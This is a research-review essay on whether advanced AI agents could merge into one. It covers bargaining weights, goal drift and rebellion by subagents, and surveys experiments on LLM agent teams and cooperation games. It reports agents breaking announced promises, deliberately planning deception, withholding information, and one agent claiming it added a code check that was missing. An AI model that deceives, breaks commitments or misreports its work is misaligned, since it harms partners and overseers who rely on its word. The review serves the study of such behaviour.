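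At each step, the researchers simulated the rest of the journey 100 times to estimate how much reward the losing party still expected. The second party's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. On slippery ground, the first party lost all hope of reward at the first slip, because its beliefs had ruled slips out. Desai and colleagues note that losing parties may be tempted to end cooperation. The simulation measured this temptation but did not let the parties act on it.

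The founders could make smaller bets. In the cake example, the robot cuts the cake in half as long as both weights stay between one-third and two-thirds. If Alice and Bob agreed to keep the weights in that range, neither would ever end up with nothing, but each would expect 20 instead of 27. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* thought that people would often prefer a fair deal to an efficient but unfair one. The reviewer also doubted that parties would be willing or able to state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

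In a 2019 response to Critch's result, Dai said he expected that if AIs can merge, they will use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that agents using such a procedure can merge into an agent that also uses it. He suspected that updateless decision theory might already qualify, although he had not thought about it much. An agent that uses this theory follows the plan that would have looked best before it saw any evidence. An updateless Bob would let Alice have the red cake because he would have wanted to commit to the bet beforehand. This would remove the temptation to renegotiate, but each founder would need good evidence that the other reasons this way.

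In Dai's kind of merger, the losing founder may no longer exist to object. Critch and Russell point out that the people or organizations an AI serves usually continue to exist alongside it, and they leave that case for future work. If the founders shut down after the handover, the merged agent has no reason of its own to undo the bet, because it was built to follow the agreed rule. Only something that still serves the losing founder, such as a hidden copy or a subagent inherited from it, would want to renegotiate.

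### Founders who differ in patience

Founders can agree about every fact and still care about the future to different degrees. A discount factor is the fraction of its value that a benefit keeps if it arrives a year later. Suppose a merged agent gives equal weight to two founders, whose discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, and it can have 10 units this year or 14 next year. The 10 units count in full for both founders, so they score 10. The 14 units score 14 × (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 9.8, so the agent takes the 10 units this year.

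If the same choice instead lies a year ahead, the 10 units score 10 × 0.7 = 7, while the 14 units, which are two years away, score 14 × (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 7.42. The agent therefore plans to wait for the 14. But when the year has passed and it applies equal weights again, it takes the 10. Neither founder would change its mind like this, because the patient one always prefers the 14 and the impatient one always prefers the 10.

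Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that the problem is very general. If members of a group differ in patience, any way of combining their preferences will be inconsistent over time, unless it ignores a unanimous preference or follows only one member. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because it can produce cycles in the group's preferences. In a laboratory experiment, Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose on behalf of groups whose members discounted the future differently. Three-quarters of them favored the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2% were consistent. The published version of the theory, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), keeps the general result.

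Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the result depends on a hidden assumption, which is that the group applies the same weights afresh at every date. A group can instead judge all its plans from a fixed starting date. Each member's weight is then multiplied by that member's own discount factor every year, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1:

wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0)βᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼ(0)βⱼᵗ,

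where βᵢ is member i's discount factor and t is the number of years since the start. In the example, the weights after one year are 0.9/1.4 = 0.64 for the patient founder and 0.36 for the impatient one. Waiting for the 14 units then scores 14 × (0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5), or about 10.6, which beats 10. The agent keeps to its plan.

Millner and Heal also question the experiment. The planners made single choices between fixed options and had no chance to revisit a plan later, so the experiment could not show whether they would abandon one. Millner and Heal find some support for their own view in a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues. A model in which households have fixed weights and one shared discount rate fit the data poorly, while a model in which they follow a consistent plan with shifting weights fit much better.

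A merged agent can avoid reversing its own plans only if the impatient founder accepts a shrinking share of influence. With yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the patient founder's weight reaches 95% after five years. Even with factors of 0.999 and 0.99, it reaches 90% after about 240 years, which is soon for an agent that expects to last millions of years.

In return, the plan gives the impatient founder more of what it wants early on. Millner and Heal illustrate this with twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly while Bertha saves. If a planner gave the sisters equal weight again ten years later, it would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unfair.

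They think reweighing is more likely when different people make the decision each time. If a country discovers a huge oil field, each generation will probably decide how much to extract by weighing the opinions of the people then alive. A merged agent that continues its original plan is more like the twins under a consistent planner. If its current subagents negotiate the goals of each new successor, it is more like the country with oil, and the terms its founders agreed on may not last beyond the first few negotiations.

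### How goals could drift

The founders can foresee the changes in weight that come from bets and differences in patience and write them into the agreement, but they cannot plan for value drift in the same way. Experiments have measured such drift in language models working on long tasks, and a merged agent would have to prevent it for far longer.

One cause is competition, which Assadi argues can change what agents want as well as which agents succeed. Digital minds that are easy to copy and modify might quickly evolve to do their jobs better and gradually lose goals that don't help them compete, much as whales lost their feet. He is describing competition that nobody controls, which a merger of all the major powers would end. But a merged agent might create a milder version inside itself if it gave more computers to the subagents that produced the most.

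Even a small advantage can let one subagent's goals spread through the merged agent. Suppose one subagent in a million has slightly different goals that happen to make it work harder, so the merged agent makes 1% more copies of it than of the others in every round. After about 1,400 rounds, its descendants would make up half of all subagents. The merged agent might never notice, since by its own measures these subagents would be among its best.

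Goals may also change as the merged agent replaces itself with better designs. If each new version has a 99.9% chance of keeping the original goal, the chance that the goal survives 1,000 replacements is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Subagents in different places may also develop different goals. One that manages factories and another that negotiates with humans will have different experiences, and each may come to see its own work as the merged agent's real purpose.

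### How digital agents could preserve their goals

Human institutions change their values partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that AIs need not age or die. They can also make exact copies of themselves, use error correction to protect information, and return to an earlier state if their goals have drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in more detail in *AGI and Lock-in* that such methods could keep an institution's goals stable for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

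Error correction stores the same information several times and repairs any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. With five copies and yearly repairs, a bit is lost only if at least three copies flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 10 × (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁷. A file of a billion bits would then have about a 1% chance of containing any errors after a million years. Keeping the copies in different places would also protect the file from local accidents.

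A reliable master copy keeps small changes from adding up. In the drawing experiment that Williamson described, an owl turned into a cat because each person saw only the previous person's drawing. If everyone had seen the original owl, the last drawing would probably have been about as accurate as the first. A merged agent could compare each new design with the original, not just with the previous version. It could also replace its subagents with fresh copies before a variant had time to spread. In the example with the 1% advantage, replacing them every 100 rounds would keep the variant below three in a million.

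Resets would also erase whatever the subagents had learned, as in Shulman's superorganisms. The agent could safely keep that knowledge if it stored its goals separately from the rest of its mind, but Hanson doubts that anyone can separate them so neatly. The agent could still preserve an entire mind and restart it whenever it needed to check whether a new design had the same goals.

A perfectly preserved mind may still not know how its goal applies to something new. If the compromise includes the wishes of human beings, for example, the merged agent might have to decide whether emulated people count. It could restart saved copies of the founders and ask what they had meant, but they would have a reason to reopen the deal. A founder that had lost a large bet might find an interpretation that recovered its loss. A saved copy of the merged agent from its first day would be a safer judge because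 it would have no separate interest to defend.

The agent could try to prevent drift by refusing to think about anything that might change its goals, but that could stop progress in philosophy. It could also slow technology, since people often have to answer philosophical questions to use new inventions safely. An agent without rivals might accept this, but one with competitors could fall behind. The founders would also have to decide beforehand which changes count as drift rather than learning.

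### When the merged agent would break apart

Many of these problems would change what the merged agent does without splitting it into separate agents. It might shift the weights it gives its founders' goals according to an agreed rule. It might keep reversing its plans because its founders differed in patience, which would waste resources and might keep it from ever finishing a long project. Or the goals of the whole agent might drift together, so that the founders lose what they were promised. However, agents that expected these problems might refuse to merge.

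A split requires a part that wants something different and has enough power to leave. Suppose a group of subagents still serves one founder, and treat that founder's weight w as the share of resources that the merged agent devotes to its goal. If the group would win a fight for control with probability p, and the fight would destroy a fraction d of all resources, rebelling pays when

p(1 − d) > w.

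If the founders set their weights equal to their chances of winning a war, none of them gains by fighting. Rebellion becomes a risk when the weights change but the balance of power doesn't. Suppose a lost bet cuts a founder's weight from 0.5 to 0.1, and a fight would destroy 20% of everything. That founder's old subagents would gain by rebelling if their chance of winning was above 12.5%.

The merged agent could avoid this by moving control along with the weights. For instance, it could replace the losing founder's subagents with copies of itself before it settles any large bets. If every part is copied from one saved version and holds the compromise as its own goal, no part has a reason to fight for the losing founder's goals. A merger that keeps the founders' old organizations intact under a shared head is much more likely to break up along the original lines.

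Drift can also create new factions unrelated to the founders. Nearby subagents are fairly easy to control, because the center can inspect them often and restore them from a saved copy by force. A subagent four light-years away could drift for years before the center saw any sign of it, and by then it might prefer its new goals to those in the saved copy. If distance also gives it a strong defense, the center could not enforce a reset. A merger that held together within one solar system could still turn into many separate agents as it spread to other stars.

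## Experiments on teams of AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI agents work together, using teams of language-model agents that are often copies of one model, each with its own instructions and context window. None of these teams merges in Dai's sense, but the results give some idea of how hard it is for agents to coordinate when they have little or no conflict of interest, and whether a shared leader makes it easier.

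An early study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), examined seven popular systems that divide jobs such as writing software among several language models. With models of GPT-4o's generation, the systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 kinds, which involve poor system design, agents working at cross purposes and inadequate checking. Redesigning the systems improved results by at most 15.6%. These failures don't show how well a single agent would have done with the same resources, and later studies focused on that comparison.

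### Does a team beat one agent?

Five agents get five attempts at a problem, so they can do better than a single attempt even if their discussion is useless. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues. On average, one attempt was right 67.0% of the time and five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote among five independent answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the agents did worse with debate than with voting alone.

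Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same pattern across nine published studies. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single-agent methods that could also take several attempts or had a matched budget. One reason is that agents who have all seen the same information cannot tell one another anything new. Discussion should be more useful when each agent knows something different, but in an experiment with an open-weight model, agents that each held part of the evidence scored below random guessing among four answers.

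Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which they revised and published in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. They tested nine models, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams and single agents were given the same amount of computation. Some teams had a lead agent that assigned the work and combined the results, while others were peers that debated until they agreed. The table shows average success rates from the revised version.

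| Task | One agent | Team with a head | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could read company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see. It used up its budget on messages.

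Using a team instead of a single agent had almost no effect on average across all tasks and team designs (−0.3%). Teams tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more tasks, so using one agent will more often be the best use of a fixed budget.

This alone is not an argument for merging, because a merged agent running much of the economy would also have to use teams. If teams with a head regularly outperformed teams of peers, that would be an argument for merging, but in the table each kind of team does better on some tasks.

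### Jobs that are too big for one agent

Some jobs require a single agent to keep track of too much at once. In *AgentRadio*, Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked agents 124 difficult questions about how large software systems behave. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent fully answered 32.3% of them, while four copies that divided up the work and reviewed one another's findings answered 62.1%. The extra computing does not seem to explain the improvement, since six separate single-agent runs cost nearly as much and the best of them reached only 37.9%.

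Much of the gain came from a small change in how the agents communicated. When they had to stop working to listen for messages, the team scored 51.6%. Letting messages arrive in the background added the other 10.5 points. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 11.3 points from the same change. Four of the study's seven authors work for Coral AI Labs, the company behind the messaging tool, so independent replication would be useful. A newer model, Opus 4.8, reached 57.2% alone, so upgrading the model by one step helped nearly as much as adding three teammates.

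Far larger teams can now work together productively. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that a group of 10,000 OpenAI agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's figures, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the agents took about 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens of text. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they apparently worked alone most of the time. OpenAI's account doesn't compare them with a smaller team, so it doesn't show how much effort they wasted. But the result does show that the work of coordinating thousands of agents need not prevent them from achieving a common goal.

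### When two agents change the same code

Coordination is harder when agents cannot work separately. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same software. The features were compatible but usually affected overlapping code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could message the other, and the researchers then combined the two versions and tested the result. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on only 25% of the 652 tasks, about half as often as one agent adding both features.

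On a subset of 46 tasks, larger teams did worse, with success falling from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. A larger team has more parts that can fail, but if each agent's part failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The agents therefore seem to have interfered with one another. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds a similar limit for token use, which was lowest per agent in teams of about eight.

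A November 2026 study by Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, bears more directly on the choice between separate and merged agents. They imagined two programmers who each send an agent to change the same software without knowing about the other. In some tasks, the obvious ways of carrying out the two requests conflict, but a careful solution can satisfy both. In others, the two pieces of code have to fit together, for instance by using the same data format.

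The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 tasks. They tested three open-weight models on 155 tasks, running each model in two coding tools. The table shows how often the final software satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, conflicting | Opus 4.8, must fit together | Open-weight average, conflicting | Open-weight average, must fit together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
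| One agent delegates to two subagents | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents take turns | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents work at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Same, with messages and agreed checkpoints | 32% | 77% | 28% | 64% |
| Same, with messages and the other's full request | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

The single agent did better than two agents working at once, as one would expect if merging reduces the work of coordination. But two separate agents that took turns did about as well as one head agent with two subagents, and with the open-weight models they did better. A simple turn-taking rule therefore provided much of the benefit of a common head.

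If 100 agents take turns, each might have to wait for the other 99. The agent that goes second may also undo the first one's work. On conflicting tasks, Opus 4.8 did this in 23% of handovers. When it did, the first programmer's request succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. Showing agents the history of earlier changes made things worse, because they often mistook another agent's work for a failed attempt at their own task and replaced it. Mediratta and colleagues think a central agent would also scale poorly, because collecting requests from thousands of programmers in one place would create a bottleneck, much like the limited headquarters in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model.

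### Why identical copies still fail together

The agents in each pair were normally copies of the same model, and in *CooperBench* they knew they were teammates. Their failures therefore support Hanson's point that agents with the same values can still coordinate badly. In 58% of the failures by Opus 4.8 agents working at the same time on conflicting tasks, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two versions worked. When a single agent failed at both requests, the cause was nearly always an ordinary programming mistake.

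The agents communicated a lot, but often too late. In the Opus 4.8 runs with messaging, agents never read about a third of the messages, and only 21–23% reached the other agent before it started changing code. Even a sensible agreement could fail, for example because each agent left it to the other to combine the code.

Most of this looks like a problem of information and timing. When each agent knew the other's full request, success on conflicting tasks rose to 56%, close to the 62% for one agent. In 85% of those conversations, the agents decided who would be responsible for the disputed code. In 15% of conversations, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew, which is about the closest any of these experiments comes to a voluntary merger. But the agent that withdrew had no resources to lose and gave up only a task. Both programmers could still get everything they had asked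 for, so the agents never had to agree on how much weight to give each request.

The gap between pairs and single agents appears to be closing on tasks where the agents only need to make their work fit together. Pairs in *CooperBench* succeeded about half as often as one agent. By November, pairs of Opus 4.8 agents with messages and checkpoints reached 77% on such tasks, compared with 86% for one agent. Messages have also improved. *CooperBench* found many that were vague or inaccurate, while most of the conversations that Mediratta and colleagues studied dealt with the right part of the code. The gap is still wide when requests conflict, with pairs succeeding 32% of the time and single agents 62%. Because the two studies used different tasks, they are better evidence that the gap is closing than of how fast it is closing.

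### Agents that could help but don't

An agent may also know how to help and still not do it. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 32% of them to broken commitments. One agent, for instance, promised to add a check to the code and reported that it had, but the check was missing from the combined version. The agent gained nothing by this, so the failure looks more like poor follow-through than a clash of interests, though a human colleague who did the same might be shirking.

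*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tries to separate inability to cooperate from unwillingness. The researchers told eight language models to maximize their group's revenue, and the sender lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. The researchers then automated one side of the communication to find the source of the failures. Several capable models were withholding information even though they gained nothing by keeping it. A small reward for sharing made these models more cooperative, while models that lacked the skill roughly doubled their performance when given an explicit procedure.

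This is evidence against Dai's argument that copies with a shared goal could get whatever information they needed by asking. But an instruction to maximize group revenue differs from a goal trained into a model, and o3 is now an old model. Malenfant's experiment showed that newer models vary a lot in their willingness to help, and developers may be able to train for it. These results don't suggest that withholding information is unavoidable in AI teams.

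### Do subagents do what the head wants?

The experiment with two programmers also gives a rough measure of how much delegation lowers success. One Opus 4.8 agent succeeded in 62% of conflicting cases and 86% of the others when it did both tasks itself, and in 58% and 77% when it passed each request to a subagent. With delegation, it kept about 94% of its success rate in the conflicting cases and 90% in the others, while the open-weight models kept about 77% and 82%.

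These figures are a useful comparison for the compliance rate in Williamson's model, though they don't measure the same thing. They suggest that present systems are nearer to 90% than to 99%, a difference that matters a great deal over many levels of a hierarchy. The estimate for Opus 4.8 is shaky because it rests on differences of only two tasks out of 50 and three out of 35. The subagents also shared the head's model and training, which makes them easier to direct than subagents inherited from a former rival.

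Writing good instructions is part of the difficulty. In the system described in *SearchSwarm* (2026), a subagent gets only the context the main agent puts in its brief, and the main agent sees only the final report. If the report cites no sources, the main agent can't tell a well-supported conclusion from an invented one. Economists call this a hidden-information problem, and it arises even if the subagent has exactly the same goals as the main agent. *SwarmBench* (2026) lists other common mistakes, such as giving a subagent a vague role like "help me think" or starting several subagents that do the same work.

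Deciding which agent should do what can be harder than coordinating the work afterward. *CoCoBench* (2026) tested models on 897 planning tasks for teams of embodied agents such as robots, with one model planning centrally. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 84.8% of them and Claude Opus 4.8 on 78.5%. Both did very well when the difficulty was putting steps in order or keeping two agents from using the same thing at once. On tasks about dividing up the work, they succeeded on only 57.3% and 38.1%. The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 89.4% of those tasks, so general ability does not guarantee that a model will be good at planning for a team.

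A capable leader can help a team of agents with unequal abilities. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), models that solved mazes well alone often did worse in pairs, and letting the stronger model lead recovered much of the loss. Unequal agents might get the same benefit by merging, but they might also get it from an ordinary contract that puts the stronger agent in charge of a project.

### Goal drift over long tasks

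A subagent that starts with the right goal may drift from it during a long task. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing goals over more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. All the agents tended to drift further from the original goal when they had to adapt over a long period and were under pressure to abandon it.

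Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026) had agents run a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and told them to maximize its profits. Newer models largely kept to this goal when the researchers pushed them toward another. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, and could read the record of its actions, they often drifted too.

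That weakness matters for a merged agent that regularly replaces its subagents to keep their goals stable. Replacing a subagent with a fresh copy does little to prevent drift if the copy starts by reading its predecessor's notes and adopts the mistakes in them. A head could have a separate copy check the notes against the original goal before passing them on, which would avoid losing the information in them by withholding them altogether.

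In both experiments, the agents got their goals from written instructions and had to keep them for one session. A merged agent's designers would presumably try to build its goal in more deeply, and they would need it to last far longer. The improvement since 2025 is therefore encouraging for people who want to keep subagents on task, but it is little evidence of whether a compromise could last for centuries.

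## Experiments on bargaining and broken agreements

In the coding experiments, both programmers could get everything they asked for, so neither agent had a reason to cheat the other. The founders of a merger might have one. Researchers study incentives to cheat with simple games, first with people and now with language models. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator earns nothing.

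### Cooperation without enforcement

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six model configurations on this game and three similar ones, telling each model to maximize its own points. When playing only once, newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to a review cited in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026).

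Affonso's own study covered 25 models and 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 punished cheaters, cooperating 93% of the time after the other player cooperated but only 4.5% after the other player defected.

Nobody can punish a defection in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, compared with 10–20% for people. Gemini's behavior is more worrying because the last stage of a merger resembles a last round, in that a founder that has shut down cannot retaliate. However, Affonso tested these two models only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each pairing. Models may also cooperate more when they don't know which round is last. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic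 Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, models that hadn't been told this cooperated 89–95% of the time through round 15.

### Promises that nobody enforces

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced a certain action, then let them choose freely. The models did something else 56.6% of the time. Some of these deviations helped everyone. In a fishing game where the lake collapses if the total catch is too large, models often tried to save the lake by catching fewer fish than they had announced. When deviating would benefit the model but harm the group, models deviated 38% of the time. However, the researchers had written the announcements, so the models were not breaking promises they had made themselves.

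A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had groups of five agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish gives a diner 5 more units of enjoyment and costs 6 more, but the diner pays only a fifth of the extra cost. Everyone therefore has a reason to order it, although each diner earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one.

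GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in this game, and its private notes nearly always showed that it had planned to. Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round, but only 6% in the second and 12–28% after that. In another game, where the group's reward depends on the lowest effort any member makes, Opus 4.6 kept every announcement. A model's honesty can therefore depend on what it stands to gain.

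Honesty did not always lead to cooperation. When one Claude agent joined four GPT agents, both models at first usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully, but still earned 2 each instead of 3.

Llama 4 Maverick fared much worse in mixed groups because it tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced they would. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though the agents rated one another's trustworthiness after each one. If AIs from different developers tried to negotiate a merger, one could likewise treat an announcement as a commitment while the other did not.

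### Contracts and mediators

Tewolde and colleagues also measured how much enforcement helps. In one arrangement, players could sign a contract that transfers points between them based on their actions. Suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the defector's payoff then falls from 3 to 1, and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, because it always earns 2 points and defecting always earns 1.

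In another arrangement, players could let a mediator choose for them, and its choice could depend on which other players had done the same. This resembles the toy game about Dai's proposal, in which a machine cooperates only if everyone has handed over control. The models designed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

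| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no enforcement | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with a record of each one's past play | 32% | Not simulated |
| Same, with records of earlier partners too | 23% | Not simulated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Competition between models therefore made cooperation more common when the same partners met repeatedly or could use a mediator or contract, and rarer when they played only once without enforcement. Cooperation was surprisingly low when models could see their partners' reputations, and they even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with newcomers who had no record. But *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models cooperate more with partners who have a good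 reputation, so how researchers present the records may matter.

These results support Dai's expectation that AIs would use enforceable agreements, but also show how agents could cooperate without merging. The models kept their separate goals and still got most of the gain through contracts. In both arrangements, though, the researchers' software carried out the agreement, and no player could overpower it. The last two blocs in Dai's scenario would have to build such an enforcer themselves.

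### Bargaining over the terms

The models in *CoopEval* only had to agree on rules for a small game. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder task, in which two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of the same color, and one player has the red chips while the other has the blue ones. The players can promise to spend their own chips on each other's moves. The six models tested broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

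When software enforced a contract about who would pay for which squares, the players' joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with such a contract and 61% without one. When the contract was in ordinary language and another model interpreted it during the game, both finished 46% of the time. The players seemed to assume that this kind of contract covered everything they needed, so they turned down other useful trades. A compromise goal in ordinary language could create similar trouble if the merged agent's parts assumed it covered more than it did.

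On other boards, one player could earn 70 points alone while the other could earn nothing. Together they could earn 140, leaving an extra 70 points to share. Yet without a contract, no model reached an outcome better for both players. Enforced contracts about squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but brought the stronger player no significant gain. A powerful AI would have little reason to merge with a weaker one on such terms.

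Equal players seem to reach agreement more easily. In one of Affonso's games, two players each demand a share of a prize, and both get nothing if their demands total more than 100%. Models mostly demanded between 32% and 51%, and those that cooperated more in other games did not demand less.

### Reading the other player's program

Some supporters of merging hope AIs will trust each other because they can inspect each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested a simple version of this idea. Agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play games for them, and each program could read the other's code. The agents wrote a new program for each of ten matches, so they could respond to earlier results.

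The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and the rest to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulation where the most successful type spreads, a population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma could end up with only honest cooperators or only deceivers, depending on the starting mix. In a less familiar game of collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximize their score replaced both other types. Being able to read code therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

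The programs also made less use of each other's code over time and relied more on how the opponent had played. That works in a repeated game, but a founder gets only one chance to hand over everything it owns, so it would have to judge the other's code correctly beforehand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked models whether each of 239 short programs would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. If an agent would gain 10 units by merging with an honest partner and lose 100 to a cheater, it would need to be at least 91% sure that its partner was honest (0.91 × 10 ≈ 0.09 × 100). Newer models can probably read such programs more accurately, but an advanced AI would be far harder to read than a short program.

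### Do more capable models exploit more?

Early studies suggested that reasoning makes models more selfish. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated much less when it reasoned step by step in a one-shot game about contributing to a common pool. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also describes reasoning models as free riders in such games. But Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect in one-shot games with or without reasoning.

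Affonso found that the company that developed a model is a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 reached 48%. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. These swings make it risky to use a trend across a few generations to predict how later models will behave.

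When agreements are enforceable, capable models have an advantage. With a mediator available, GPT-4o obtained only 24% of the gain from full cooperation, while Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning obtained 87%. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that using the mediator was the best choice but chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have earned under full cooperation, which was possible only at other players' expense. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too generous, earned 56%. A contract can make players cooperate and still leave one of them with much less than an equal share.

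### Alliances and gradual trust among people

People often trust strangers even without a contract, but they gain little money from it on average. In a standard trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Affonso cites averages of about half for the share of their money that senders pass on and about 37% for the share of the tripled amount that receivers return. A sender who starts with $10 and passes on $5 would get back about $5.55.

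Herbst and colleagues ran contests in which players who had chosen to form an alliance were better at overcoming free-riding than players whom the experimenters had assigned to one.

An alliance is harder to hold together after it wins. In related laboratory contests, allies fought each other more, and more intensely, when their contributions to the joint effort had been unequal. Letting them declare that they would not attack each other did not make a peaceful division more likely. These empty declarations resemble the announcements that language models broke. An alliance that only promises to share may therefore not survive its victory. There is little comparable evidence from studies of language models. Wyse and colleagues leave coalitions of more than two AI agents for future work, as do Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner.

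Founders might also build trust by starting small. In *One Step at a Time*, groups played a game in which a joint project succeeds only if everyone contributes. Groups were most successful at reaching high contributions when the required amount rose gradually, rather than starting high or jumping suddenly. Players in this game worry that others will fail to contribute, but nobody can take the others' money.

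The evidence is weaker when a partner can cheat. Kurzban, Rigdon and colleagues (2008), in *Incremental Approaches to Establishing Trust*, compared small, growing investments in a partner with a single investment and other alternatives, with mixed results. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, showed in theory and in experiments that two players sometimes earn less in total when they can build trust gradually than when they must choose between full trust and none.

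Caution can mean giving up large gains from cooperation. Suppose full trust in an honest partner earns 10 units a round for ten rounds, while a cheater takes 50 units in the first round and ends the relationship. Someone who starts with a tenth of full trust and adds a tenth each round earns 55 units from an honest partner instead of 100, but loses only 5 to a cheater instead of 50. Full trust is better on average if more than half of all partners are honest. A patient cheater would also wait until the stakes were high, so good behavior in the early rounds would be weak evidence of honesty.

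### From small games to a merger

The language models in these experiments played for points, usually for about ten rounds. They had no factories or computers to lose, and a real chance to seize a rival's resources could be a much stronger incentive to break an agreement. Ten rounds are also too few to show whether an agreement would survive a large change in the balance of power.

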